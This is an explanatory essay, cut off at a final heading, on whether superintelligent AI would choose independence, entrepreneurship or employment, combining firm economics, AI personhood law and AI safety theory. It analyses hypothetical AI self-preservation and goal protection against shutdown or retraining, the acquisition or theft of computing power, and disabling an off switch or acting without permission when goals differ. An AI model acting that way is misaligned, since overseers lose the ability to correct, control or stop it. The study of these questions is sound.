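# Would superintelligent AI prefer independence, entrepreneurship or employment? What economic theory and the evidence say

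## What it would mean for an AI to be independent, an entrepreneur or an employee

Some people work for themselves, some run businesses, and most take a wage and follow instructions. Economists have studied why for about a century. If developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than any person, those systems might also work for themselves, own or direct firms, or work for someone else. Which they do would affect who keeps what they produce and who could tell them to stop. Nobody has observed such a system, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from arguments about goals, the economics of firms and contracts, human choices, and the behaviour of present AI systems.

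Superintelligence usually means an artificial mind that outdoes the best humans at practically every intellectual task. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind on how AI could reshape firms, uses a stricter definition. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and separates competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work with others without loss as the group grows). Under this definition, a system is superintelligent only if it beats every human on both, and coordinates so well that a bigger group always produces more per member than a smaller one. An AI that designed better drugs than any living chemist would not qualify if fifty copies of it coordinated poorly on a shared project.

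### The three arrangements

Suppose an AI that designs medicines can use data about a disease to propose better molecules than any human team can.

An independent AI would act on its own account, with no one entitled to give it orders. It could sell its services to drug companies, setting its own price, turning down problems it found dull and stopping when it chose. A client could refuse to pay for a bad molecule but could not tell the AI to spend the next week on a different disease. An independent AI would not need customers, either. If someone gave it enough computing time, it could study malaria on its own behalf.

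Entrepreneurship here means owning or directing a business, bearing its risk and keeping what is left after paying everyone else. An AI that owned a drug laboratory, for example, would rent the building, hire chemists to make and test the molecules, pay them whether or not the drug worked, and keep the remainder. An AI could also do some of these things without the others. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop where an AI called Luna hires the staff and decides on stock and prices. Luna directs the business, but whether it is an entrepreneur in the full sense depends on who takes the losses and keeps the profit. An AI that ran a laboratory for shareholders who could replace it would be partly an employee.

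The AI could also be an employee working under a manager. Subordination means accepting another's authority to choose one's tasks, within limits. The manager could move the AI from antibiotics to painkillers without negotiating a new agreement, though the AI might refuse to design a poison. An employee and a contractor may do identical work for identical pay, but they differ in who chooses the next task when the agreement leaves it open.

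Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that performs it the agent. The agent may know more than the principal or want something else. (In computing, an "AI agent" is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) The medicine designer would be an agent to its clients or its manager, and a principal to the chemists in a laboratory it owned. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also applies these terms to training. The developer is the principal, the AI is the agent, and the reward that the developer specifies resembles a contract with gaps, because neither can cover every case in advance.

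### Three questions inside one

Asking whether the medicine designer would "prefer" to own its laboratory means asking at least two questions, and people often shift from these to a third that isn't about preference.

The question of which arrangement an AI would prefer can mean three things. The first is which arrangement the AI would want as an end in itself, which philosophers call a terminal preference. The second is which would help the AI get something else it wants, an instrumental preference. The third is which would survive competition, or which the AI's makers would impose. "Preference" here means a steady disposition to choose one thing over another, and implies nothing about feelings.

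The answers can differ for a single system. Suppose training has left the medicine designer with a mild liking for working under direction and a strong aim of reducing deaths from malaria. It would prefer employment for its own sake. But if its manager has assigned it to baldness because that is more profitable, its aim gives it a reason to want its own laboratory. If the manager instead works on malaria and has equipment the AI could never afford, the AI serves its aim best by staying. Perhaps neither its liking nor its aim decides the outcome. If a rival laboratory can run an equally good system that accepts any assignment, customers have little reason to wait for one that insists on ownership, and its developer has strong reason to retrain it.

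Imas and colleagues give a numerical example in which competition determines whether programmers work alone or in firms, and none of them values freedom or minds taking orders. Six human programmers, all poor writers, each produce 3.6 units of output as solo contractors. In a single firm of six they produce 5.0 each, because they can divide the work. If six more programmers arrive, the twelve split into two firms, since one firm of twelve would produce only 4.8 each. If the example included a taste for independence, a programmer who insisted on working alone would give up roughly a quarter of the output he could produce in the team. A strong enough taste might make that worthwhile, but in a market where firms barely break even, someone has to bear the loss.

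The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. If a researcher asks the medicine designer whether it would like to own a laboratory, its answer is a stated preference. Economists would call it a revealed preference if the researcher instead offered the AI a choice between a fixed allowance of computing time and a risky share of a drug's revenue, and held it to that choice. Revealed preferences are usually better evidence because the AI loses something if it misstates what it wants. But they do not show whether an AI that picks the revenue share values ownership itself or only wants the money for malaria research. Researchers cannot use either method to learn which arrangements would survive competition.

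Present AI systems may not have preferences stable enough to measure. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, but point out that the models' training data included economics textbooks. They also cite work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable at all.

### How an AI differs from a human worker

Most of the economics in this area concerns people, and some of it will not carry over. Four differences do most of the damage.

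People can earn more when their skills are scarce. In the example from Imas and colleagues, each of the six programmers earns 1.49, about six times what he would get by not working, because buyers want far more output than six people can supply. An AI would not earn this premium, because a firm that holds its weights (the numbers that training fixes and that determine its behaviour) can run another copy for the cost of the computing. The medicine designer would also have less leverage than a star chemist if it threatened to resign, since an identical system could take over the project.

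Copying also makes it unclear who is choosing. "The AI" could mean one running copy or all of them. A thousand copies could fill every post in the laboratory, including the manager's. Imas and colleagues note that copies of one model can pass each other their complete working state and pursue a common objective. It isn't obvious that a system taking orders from a copy of itself has a boss in the sense that a person does.

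Employers hire people whose tastes are already formed, whereas an AI's preferences come from its training. Hadfield and Koh explain that a language model usually first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and developers then adjust it towards outputs that human raters score highly or that fit a set of written principles. Most humans dislike work to some degree, and much of what firms do is pay and supervise people who would rather be elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design an AI's rewards so that it has no wish to shirk, which would make much of that supervision unnecessary.

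The same paper stresses that developers do not fully know what dispositions their training produces. It cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to insert security flaws into computer code. The model also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin, though nobody had trained it to give that advice. Because narrow training can have such broad effects, a developer who trains an AI to be a contented employee should not be certain of getting one.

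An AI also runs on hardware that somebody owns. A person who resigns can still think, and may need only a laptop and some savings to start working for herself. The AI that designs medicines can think only while chips in a data centre run it, and whoever controls the chips can charge rent, switch it off or load a different model. To become independent, it must first buy, be given or take a supply of computing power.

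### What the law allowed in 2026

The remaining difference is legal. A human worker can own things and sign contracts, but an AI generally cannot, because it lacks legal personality, the standing to hold rights and duties in its own name. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, considers whether AI should have that standing. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that legal personality brings the ability to own property, hold rights and owe obligations, enter contracts, and sue and be sued. The set of rights and duties can vary, and companies already have a different set from people. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thought it unclear that any present system was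 advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expected lawmakers to consider the option more often if the technology moved quickly.

Without the legal standing to own property or make contracts, an AI that designs medicines cannot own a laboratory, sell its services or, strictly speaking, be an employee. It can do the work of each role, but a person or company has to sign the contracts and receive the money. When people in 2026 call an AI system an employee, they are describing how it takes instructions; its legal status is closer to that of laboratory equipment.

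Several American states have legislated against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside weather, plants and bodies of water. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged the Utah law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, clarifies that a "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

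*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay based on a survey of these measures, reports that such bills have appeared in twelve states since 2022. Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending in June 2026, bears directly on entrepreneurship. It would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

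Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may take the opposite approach. A draft law there would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" and let AI agents serve as its legally recognised managers in state-supervised tests. Stan (2026) explains in *Delaware AIC* that the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. Cawley (2026) reports in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* that it would need only one human. Quinn found on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the state's legislature. Argentina's President Javier Milei has promised "non-human corporations", but the bill behind the phrase requires a human administrator to oversee each one, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Both plans concern who may run a company, and a manager's post carries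 no claim on the profits. The medicine designer might therefore one day lawfully direct a Delaware laboratory without owning anything.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold AI agents accountable. Lawmakers could require every AI that makes contracts to have a registered human or firm that answers for whatever it does, but courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Lawmakers could instead let people sue the AI itself, as they did with corporations. That would work only if the AI had assets in its own name for a court to seize, so a legislature concerned only with liability, and not with AI rights, might end up letting AI systems own property.

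### Four expectations

Many writers on AI risk expect a superintelligent system to seek independence, because almost any goal is easier to pursue when nobody can interrupt (the idea behind "instrumental convergence"). Others expect it to serve willingly, because its makers will have shaped what it wants. Hadfield and Koh lean this way in their remarks on shirking, though they don't forecast it. A third view is that AI systems will merge into large hierarchies. In the model of Imas and colleagues, the market shifts suddenly towards giant AI-heavy firms once AI coordinates well enough, but they present this as a consequence of their assumptions, not a prediction. A fourth view is that the question has no general answer, because AI systems with different goals, makers and rivals would end up in different roles.

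The first three arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different things. The case for independence is mostly about what would serve an AI's goals, the case for willing service is about what it would like for its own sake, and the case for hierarchies is about what competition rewards. An AI that designs medicines could enjoy its job in an enormous firm and still have a reason to leave if independence would serve its goals better.

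## What an agent's goals imply about taking orders

Several writers think that almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to avoid taking orders. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

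The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Extra computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. If someone changed its goal to checkers, it would stop trying to play chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. The robot would have these reasons even if nobody gave it a fear of death or a love of money.

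An employer holds most of the powers that the chess robot has reason to escape, though Omohundro's list doesn't include a dislike of having a boss. The manager of the AI that designs medicines can reassign it to baldness treatments, retrain it to care about baldness or shut it down, and the laboratory owns the chips it runs on. If Omohundro is right, the AI has a reason to avoid this kind of job unless the job offers something that makes up for the employer's control.

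*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), sets out two claims behind this way of thinking. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, or only to do what its employer tells it. High intelligence alone therefore doesn't determine whether an AI would want a job. Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily produce the one they wanted.

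The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, because the same few things help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also gives exceptions, some of them relevant to employment. An agent might change its goals to become trustworthy, for instance by making itself value keeping promises for its own sake and letting others verify the change. An AI that wanted access to a laboratory might do this to get hired. Bostrom also acknowledges that other powerful agents complicate the thesis in ways nobody fully understands. If rivals have already taken the available resources, a latecomer may find none worth pursuing.

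### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument into mathematics. A small decision tree shows how the proof works. Suppose the medicine designer can either sign a permanent contract to work on antibiotics, or stay independent and choose later whether to work on malaria or painkillers.

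```
Start --- sign the contract ----> antibiotics
     \
      --- stay independent ----> choose ---> malaria

\

---> painkillers
```

Without ties, the three projects can be ranked in six ways. An AI should sign if it has one of the two rankings that put antibiotics first, and stay independent if it has one of the four that put malaria or painkillers first.

The general proof pairs each goal that favours signing with a different goal that favours independence, by swapping the values placed on antibiotics and malaria. Goals that favour signing therefore cannot be in the majority. The goals that rank painkillers highest are left out of this pairing, and they also favour independence.

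Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each project's worth is a random number between 0 and 1, the antibiotics contract is worth 1/2 on average, while the better of the other two projects is worth 2/3. By this measure, independence gives the AI more power, and it is also the best choice for most goals.

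A real AI might not meet the theorem's assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of situations and actions, and the agent always knows which situation it is in.
- The agent behaves optimally, so it never misses the course that best serves its goal.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as the two independent projects contain a match for the single project under contract.
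- "Most goals" means most of the ways of reassigning the same values among the possible situations, with each way counting equally.

The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, and that it can never leave the "off" state. Under those conditions, staying on is better for most goals. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding an immediate death is better for most goals, even though few of those goals resemble the game's actual score. They expect their main conclusions to hold in less idealised settings but have not proved it. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

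Even under these assumptions, the action that brings more power isn't always the best one. Turner's later work *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case where one action brings more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of goals. The same numbers would apply to a traveller choosing between a distant airport that serves three cities and a nearby station that serves two of them. The airport offers more destinations, but she should go there only if she wants the third city.

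The theorem is about options, and sometimes a job offers more of them than independence does. Suppose the independent AI could afford only enough computing power to work on antibiotics, while a laboratory would let it choose between malaria and painkillers. Under most goals, the AI would then prefer the job. The job is less attractive if the manager makes the later choice. If the manager picks between malaria and painkillers without regard to what the AI wants, the job is worth 1/2 on average, which is 1/6 less than if the AI chose for itself. Good equipment could make up for this. If the laboratory's equipment made every project more than a third more productive, the AI would do better on average under the manager than by choosing between the same projects itself without the equipment.

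### Trained goals and bounded tasks

An obvious objection is that developers train AI systems for particular purposes, so a count of all possible goals may be a poor guide to the goals that training produces. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

This makes the theorem more useful as a warning about mistakes than as a prediction. If developers miss the goal they aimed for and instil another more or less arbitrarily, most of the possible goals favour keeping options open. But nobody has shown that training errors are this arbitrary. The insecure-code experiment in the previous section shows only that training can have surprising effects.

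Even if training succeeds, the goal the makers chose can still conflict with a manager's orders. To remove the conflict, the makers would have to give the AI a final goal of serving, or a goal so limited that independence would not help the AI achieve it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that researchers have been too quick to picture superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A medicine designer built this way might receive a description of a protein, return ten candidate molecules within the hour and stop. It would have no plans for the following week, and so no reason to care who decided what it did then. Drexler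 accepts that people can build more open-ended agents. In a sentence quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he calls agents one class of product and says that progress does not require them.

Bostrom had already argued that a limited goal may not be enough to make an agent stop. He imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can recount them to check for mistakes, then acquire more resources and count again. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent will continue as long as it has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it values. A service in Drexler's sense would stop anyway, because its time and resources run out. Omohundro thinks a powerful enough system would treat such limits as problems to solve. That would be true of an AI with goals beyond those limits, which Drexler's services are not supposed to have. The two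 sides mostly disagree about whether very capable systems will have goals that outlast their tasks.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, makes a more practical criticism. It still accepts much of Drexler's picture but says he neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. His report had left the impression that developers would train a new system from scratch for every task. If one model does thousands of jobs instead, it brings whatever dispositions it acquired in training to each of them. It still might not have long-term goals, but the fact that a job is narrow would no longer be good evidence of that.

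### A weaker tendency

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Part of Gallow's case is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he doesn't plan to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk quickly would have no reason to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related objection that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

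 The same paper examines two accounts that philosophers have offered, one based on probability and the other on fit.

Gallow proves that when an agent with random goals faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is consistent with the decision tree above, where independence led to a further choice. In a sequence of choices, Gallow does find a tendency to keep options open. He imagines an AI that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Only one plan takes today's prize and all the others begin with waiting, so an AI with random goals will probably wait. He also finds that agents tend to choose acts that leave less to chance and to preserve their own goals.

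Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or resources. In another of his examples, an AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Playing allows more choices later, so an AI with random goals is more likely to prefer it, despite a one in six risk of death. By the same reasoning, a tendency to keep options open would not always lead an AI to choose independence. Gallow also lets an agent care about how a result is reached, whereas many earlier models included only the result. An AI might prefer a molecule it designed under direction to the same molecule designed alone.

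Critics disagree about whether an agent has reason to preserve its goals, which matters here because retraining may be an employer's strongest power over an AI. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve them. If the medicine designer stops caring about malaria and then neglects the disease, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. Gallow's calculation starts before the goals change. An AI that keeps its goals can later pick whichever of two outcomes it now prefers, while a retrained AI will pick whichever its new goals favour. Gallow's approach seems more useful for predicting behaviour, since an AI deciding whether to accept retraining still has its old goals.

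### When an agent gains by deferring

Goals can also give an AI a reason to accept control. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

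Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so it can expect 6. If she instead errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 - 10e. This is more than the 2 it can expect from acting at once as long as e is below 0.4.

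That threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so with equal stakes on both sides, the robot does better by deferring when the human is less likely to err than it is. The table shows how quickly the case for deferring weakens as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring pays if she errs less than |
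|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

If the robot could learn the action's value before deciding, it would act when the action was good and refrain when it was bad. In the original example, it could then expect a payoff of 6 without consulting anyone. Deferring to the human would not raise that payoff, and would lower it if the human ever made mistakes.

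Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human always acts rationally on her own preferences, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. If it is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only when she is perfectly rational. In their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

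They also derive a formula for the gain from waiting when the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve:

gain = σ² × D - |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of its belief, which measures how unsure it is. D measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most from waiting when it is unsure and she can tell good actions from bad ones. The stronger the robot's opinion, the more it expects to lose by being overruled.

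Other papers have relaxed the original model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, on the grounds that the original's assumptions about these were typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human with limited reasoning ability and again find that an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

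Developers can't secure obedience just by making an AI very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less certain than its evidence warranted produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a superintelligent system would presumably have a great many.

Such a system would also know more than its overseer about most things, though perhaps not everything. The medicine designer's manager might know that patients in a certain region refuse injections. Even an AI that knew exactly what the manager valued could make a mistake if it didn't know this. But in the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. If the medicine designer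 could read a survey of the patients, it would have less reason to wait for its manager.

### When the goals differ

So far the robot has wanted what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose decision is unrelated to the value at stake, in which case the robot never gains by waiting for it. A skilled manager with different goals can be just as unhelpful to the AI. Suppose the medicine designer is certain that a malaria project is worth 10 by its own standards, and its manager, who cares about profit, would approve it with probability 0.6. Asking permission then has an expected value of 6, compared with 10 for going ahead without asking.

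Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human to a company and the robot to an employee, but the human in their game can only stop the robot, whereas a manager can also give an employee a different task. The robot benefits from the human's knowledge, but it could often get that benefit without accepting her authority. An independent AI could ask a specialist for an opinion, follow it when the specialist was more reliable than its own guess, and ignore it otherwise. In the example, it would get the larger of 2 and 6 - 10e.

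The game therefore supports listening to others more than it supports working for them. An AI would have a reason to accept authority if the other party would otherwise withhold its knowledge or equipment. Bostrom's agent that learns to value its own promises might make such a bargain.

Independence is useful to an AI when its goals differ from its principal's, and deference is useful when the principal knows something it doesn't. An AI can face both situations in the same job. Neither argument shows that it would prefer either arrangement for its own sake. The chess robot guards its off switch so that it can play more chess, and the robot in the off-switch game defers to the human because it might be wrong. Either would behave differently if the payoffs changed. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates with people only to serve its goal would stop as soon as something else served that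 goal better. An AI that preferred employment for its own sake would stay even if doing so was somewhat worse for its other goals, and researchers can look for such a preference only by experiment.

### Why wanting independence is not wanting a business

An AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have good reason to want chips and no interruptions. It might start a company to pay for the chips, but it could also earn them as an employee, ask for a donation or, as Omohundro fears, steal them. Gallow's point about billionaires applies here, since the company's money would be useful but sales and payroll would take time away from calculating pi.

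Gallow's finding about chance might count against entrepreneurship, since a new company's results depend on customers and rivals that its owner can't control. But the effect is small, and a risky company could still be the best route to an ambitious goal.

Owning a business can also leave an AI with less freedom to choose its work. If the medicine designer borrowed money to open its own laboratory, it would have to repay the lender and pay its chemists every month. Nobody could order it to work on baldness, but it might have to anyway if baldness drugs were the only ones that sold.

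## Why firms and employment exist

A drug company that needs a new molecule can buy the design from an independent supplier or employ a designer and tell her what to work on. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Coase (1937) pointed out that a workman who moves from one department to another does so because someone orders him to, not because prices have changed. Other economists of the 1930s described an economy in which workers moved in response to prices to wherever they were most useful, with nobody in charge, and had little to say about why a company would have employees.

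Economists have several explanations for why firms and employment exist. Each explanation relies on something that people find difficult or unpleasant, such as haggling or doing dull work. A very capable AI might not find these things difficult or unpleasant, in which case the theory could favour a different arrangement.

### The cost of using a market

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. A company that bought chemistry by the hour would have to find the going price and negotiate a contract each time. It couldn't easily buy a year of chemistry in advance, because it wouldn't yet know which tasks it would need. Under an employment contract, the chemist agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits in return for a wage, and the employer can choose the tasks later. Managing people is also costly, so a firm expands only until organising one more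 transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

Bargaining can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. Suppose running a test costs a freelance chemist 1. The test is worth either 10 or 4 to the company, with equal odds, and only the company knows which. If she asks for 4, the company always agrees and she makes 3. If she asks for 10, the company agrees half the time and she makes 4.5 on average. So she asks for 10, and half the time a worthwhile test doesn't happen. An employee would run the test whenever her employer told her to, and their average combined gain would be 6 instead of 4.5.

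*Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (Raith, 2021) builds a formal theory of employment on this kind of failure. A company and a contractor must agree before any work happens, whereas an employee does the work unless the two sides agree otherwise. Employment can also be wasteful, since an employer may order the test on a day when the chemist has something far more important to do. It generally does better when the two sides have more to gain from dealing with each other instead of with anyone else.

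That gain often grows over time. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how a company that starts with many possible suppliers can end up depending on one. A supplier might spend a year adapting its equipment to the company's needs, and the equipment would then be worth much less to any other customer. Nobody can foresee everything, so their contract has gaps. If something unexpected happens and a lot of money is at stake, either side may exploit a gap, and neither can easily walk away. If the two were parts of one firm, a shared boss could settle the dispute. But a department has weaker incentives than an independent supplier because it doesn't keep its profits.

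Williamson's theory predicts that companies will buy standard goods on the market and make more specialised ones themselves. He reports that researchers had tested the wider theory more than 800 times by 2006, and that the results broadly supported it. But most of this evidence is correlational, and companies that make specialised goods may differ from others in ways that also affect what they buy.

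People negotiate slowly, foresee little and often can't prove what they know. A superintelligent AI could presumably draft and check contracts far faster than any lawyer. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that AI agents could read each other's source code, which would let them make commitments that people can't. A company represented by such an AI might be able to prove that the chemist's test was worth only 4, and she would then have no reason to hold out for 10. Raith notes that if bargaining cost nothing, employers would gain nothing from authority, because separate deals would already be efficient. On this argument, better bargaining favours independence over employment.

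But AI could also make firms cheaper to run. Coase observed in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of using the market. The telephone, for example, makes it easier both to manage a distant factory and to buy from one. Whether it makes firms larger or smaller depends on which cost falls more. The same is true of an AI that can supervise many workers and negotiate with many suppliers.

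The ability to make binding commitments has a similar double effect. Williamson argues that a large firm can't do everything a group of small ones can by buying them and intervening only when this would help, because nobody can enforce the promises involved. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, while the old managers may neglect equipment that no longer belongs to them. If AI systems could verify each other's intentions, they could keep such promises. This would weaken one of the main limits on large hierarchies, but also one of the main reasons for having them.

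Some gaps in contracts might also be harder for AI to handle. Human business partners often fill these gaps with shared norms about what is reasonable, and Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question how to build AI agents that can do the same.

Dependence on a single partner is less of a problem if the partner is easy to copy. A human chemist who has spent years working with one laboratory's equipment takes her knowledge with her when she leaves. If the medicine designer learned the same things, anyone with access to its weights and records could give them to another copy. Raith finds that when enough workers compete for each task, buying the work task by task is always better than employment, because the buyer can offer a low price and someone will probably accept. He compares this to Uber's business model. Competing copies of the medicine designer, if there were many, might be independent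 in the way Uber's drivers are, with no boss but very little say over the price.

### Employment as accepted authority

Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) expressed the idea of obeying within limits mathematically. Whereas the two sides of a sales contract fix the task in advance, a worker under an employment contract lets the employer choose later from a limited set of tasks. Simon called this set the worker's "area of acceptance" (also known as the zone of acceptance).

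Suppose a laboratory will need either an antibiotic or a painkiller next month, with equal odds. The drug it needs will be worth 10 and the other will be worth nothing. Making the antibiotic costs the worker 2 and making the painkiller costs her 3. If they sign a contract today for the antibiotic, they can expect a joint gain of 5 - 2 = 3. If the laboratory instead employs her and can wait to order the right drug, they can expect a joint gain of 10 - 2.5 = 7.5. The wage determines how they share the gain.

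Now suppose making the painkiller costs the worker 20, perhaps because the solvents make her ill. If the employer could order either drug and always ordered the one it needed, the joint gain would be 10 - 11 = -1. No wage could make both of them better off, so the worker should keep painkillers out of her zone of acceptance. In this example, giving the employer authority over both drugs is better than the fixed contract only if making the painkiller costs her less than 12.

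The employer also has to learn something useful before choosing. With the original costs of 2 and 3, an employer that picks the right drug with probability p produces an expected gain of 10p - 2.5. This exceeds the fixed contract's gain of 3 only if p is above 0.55. An employer that is only guessing would do better to fix the task in advance.

Employers may also abuse their authority. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, tested this in the laboratory. Participants playing employers offered either a contract with a fixed task or one that let them choose the task later. There were three tasks, which cost the worker 0, 40 and 130. One of the two cheaper tasks was always the efficient choice, but which one depended on a chance event after the contract was signed. The most expensive task always earned the employer 30 more than the efficient one, and cost the worker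 90 or 130 more. The average joint gains from each arrangement were:

| Arrangement | Average joint gain |
|---|---|
| Contract fixed on the cheapest task | 95 |
| Contract fixed on the middle task | 100 |
| Employment, and the employer orders the efficient task | 160 |
| Employment, and the employer orders the most expensive task | 80 |

Employers announced in 98.2% of their employment offers that they wouldn't order the most expensive task. But when players couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next, employers ordered it about half the time. Workers became wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40%. When players could recognise each other, employers abused their power much less often, because workers could leave, and more than 80% of contracts were for employment. Unlike the field studies of Williamson's theory, this experiment changed the conditions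 deliberately, so it gives good evidence that fear of abuse makes people avoid employment. However, it used small sums of money and involved no real work.

Simon's model depends on workers disliking some tasks more than others. If the medicine designer doesn't care which drug it makes, and each costs 2 in computing, the joint gain from authority is 8. The employer can have a very wide zone of acceptance at no extra cost, and would do no harm by "abusing" it. Simon's theory therefore supports employment most strongly when the worker is an AI with no preferences between tasks.

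An AI with strong goals is in the opposite position. For the reasons given in the previous section, an AI that wanted to cure malaria would object to an assignment on baldness. The work might take it no effort, but it would use up time the AI could have spent on malaria, a loss comparable to the harm the solvents did to the human worker's health. The AI would want baldness excluded from its contract or would ask for a great deal in return. If it couldn't leave, it would also be in a worse position than the workers in the experiment, because the threat of leaving restrained their employers.

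The other requirement, that the employer learns something useful, may be harder to meet when the worker is superintelligent. Suppose the manager picks the right drug 60% of the time and the AI would pick it 95% of the time. With costs of 2 and 3, the expected gain is 3.5 if the manager chooses and 7 if the AI does. The manager does better by letting the AI choose, as long as the AI wants the right drug too. *Formal and Real Authority*, an economic model of this situation, distinguishes the right to decide from actual control over decisions, and finds that a poorly informed boss does best to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposal. The AI would still be an employee, because the manager could overrule it, but it would decide most things itself.

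Raith disagrees with Simon about what makes someone an employee. He argues that a database specialist with only one task can still be an employee because she has agreed to do it whenever her employer asks, while a contractor can decline or demand more money. On this view, the distinction between buying an AI's services and employing it is less clear than it is for people. Suppose a company pays a supplier for access to an AI that accepts every request at a fixed price. The company's contract is with the supplier, but the AI behaves like an employee who never refuses, whereas an independent AI would sometimes refuse.

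### Who should own the laboratory

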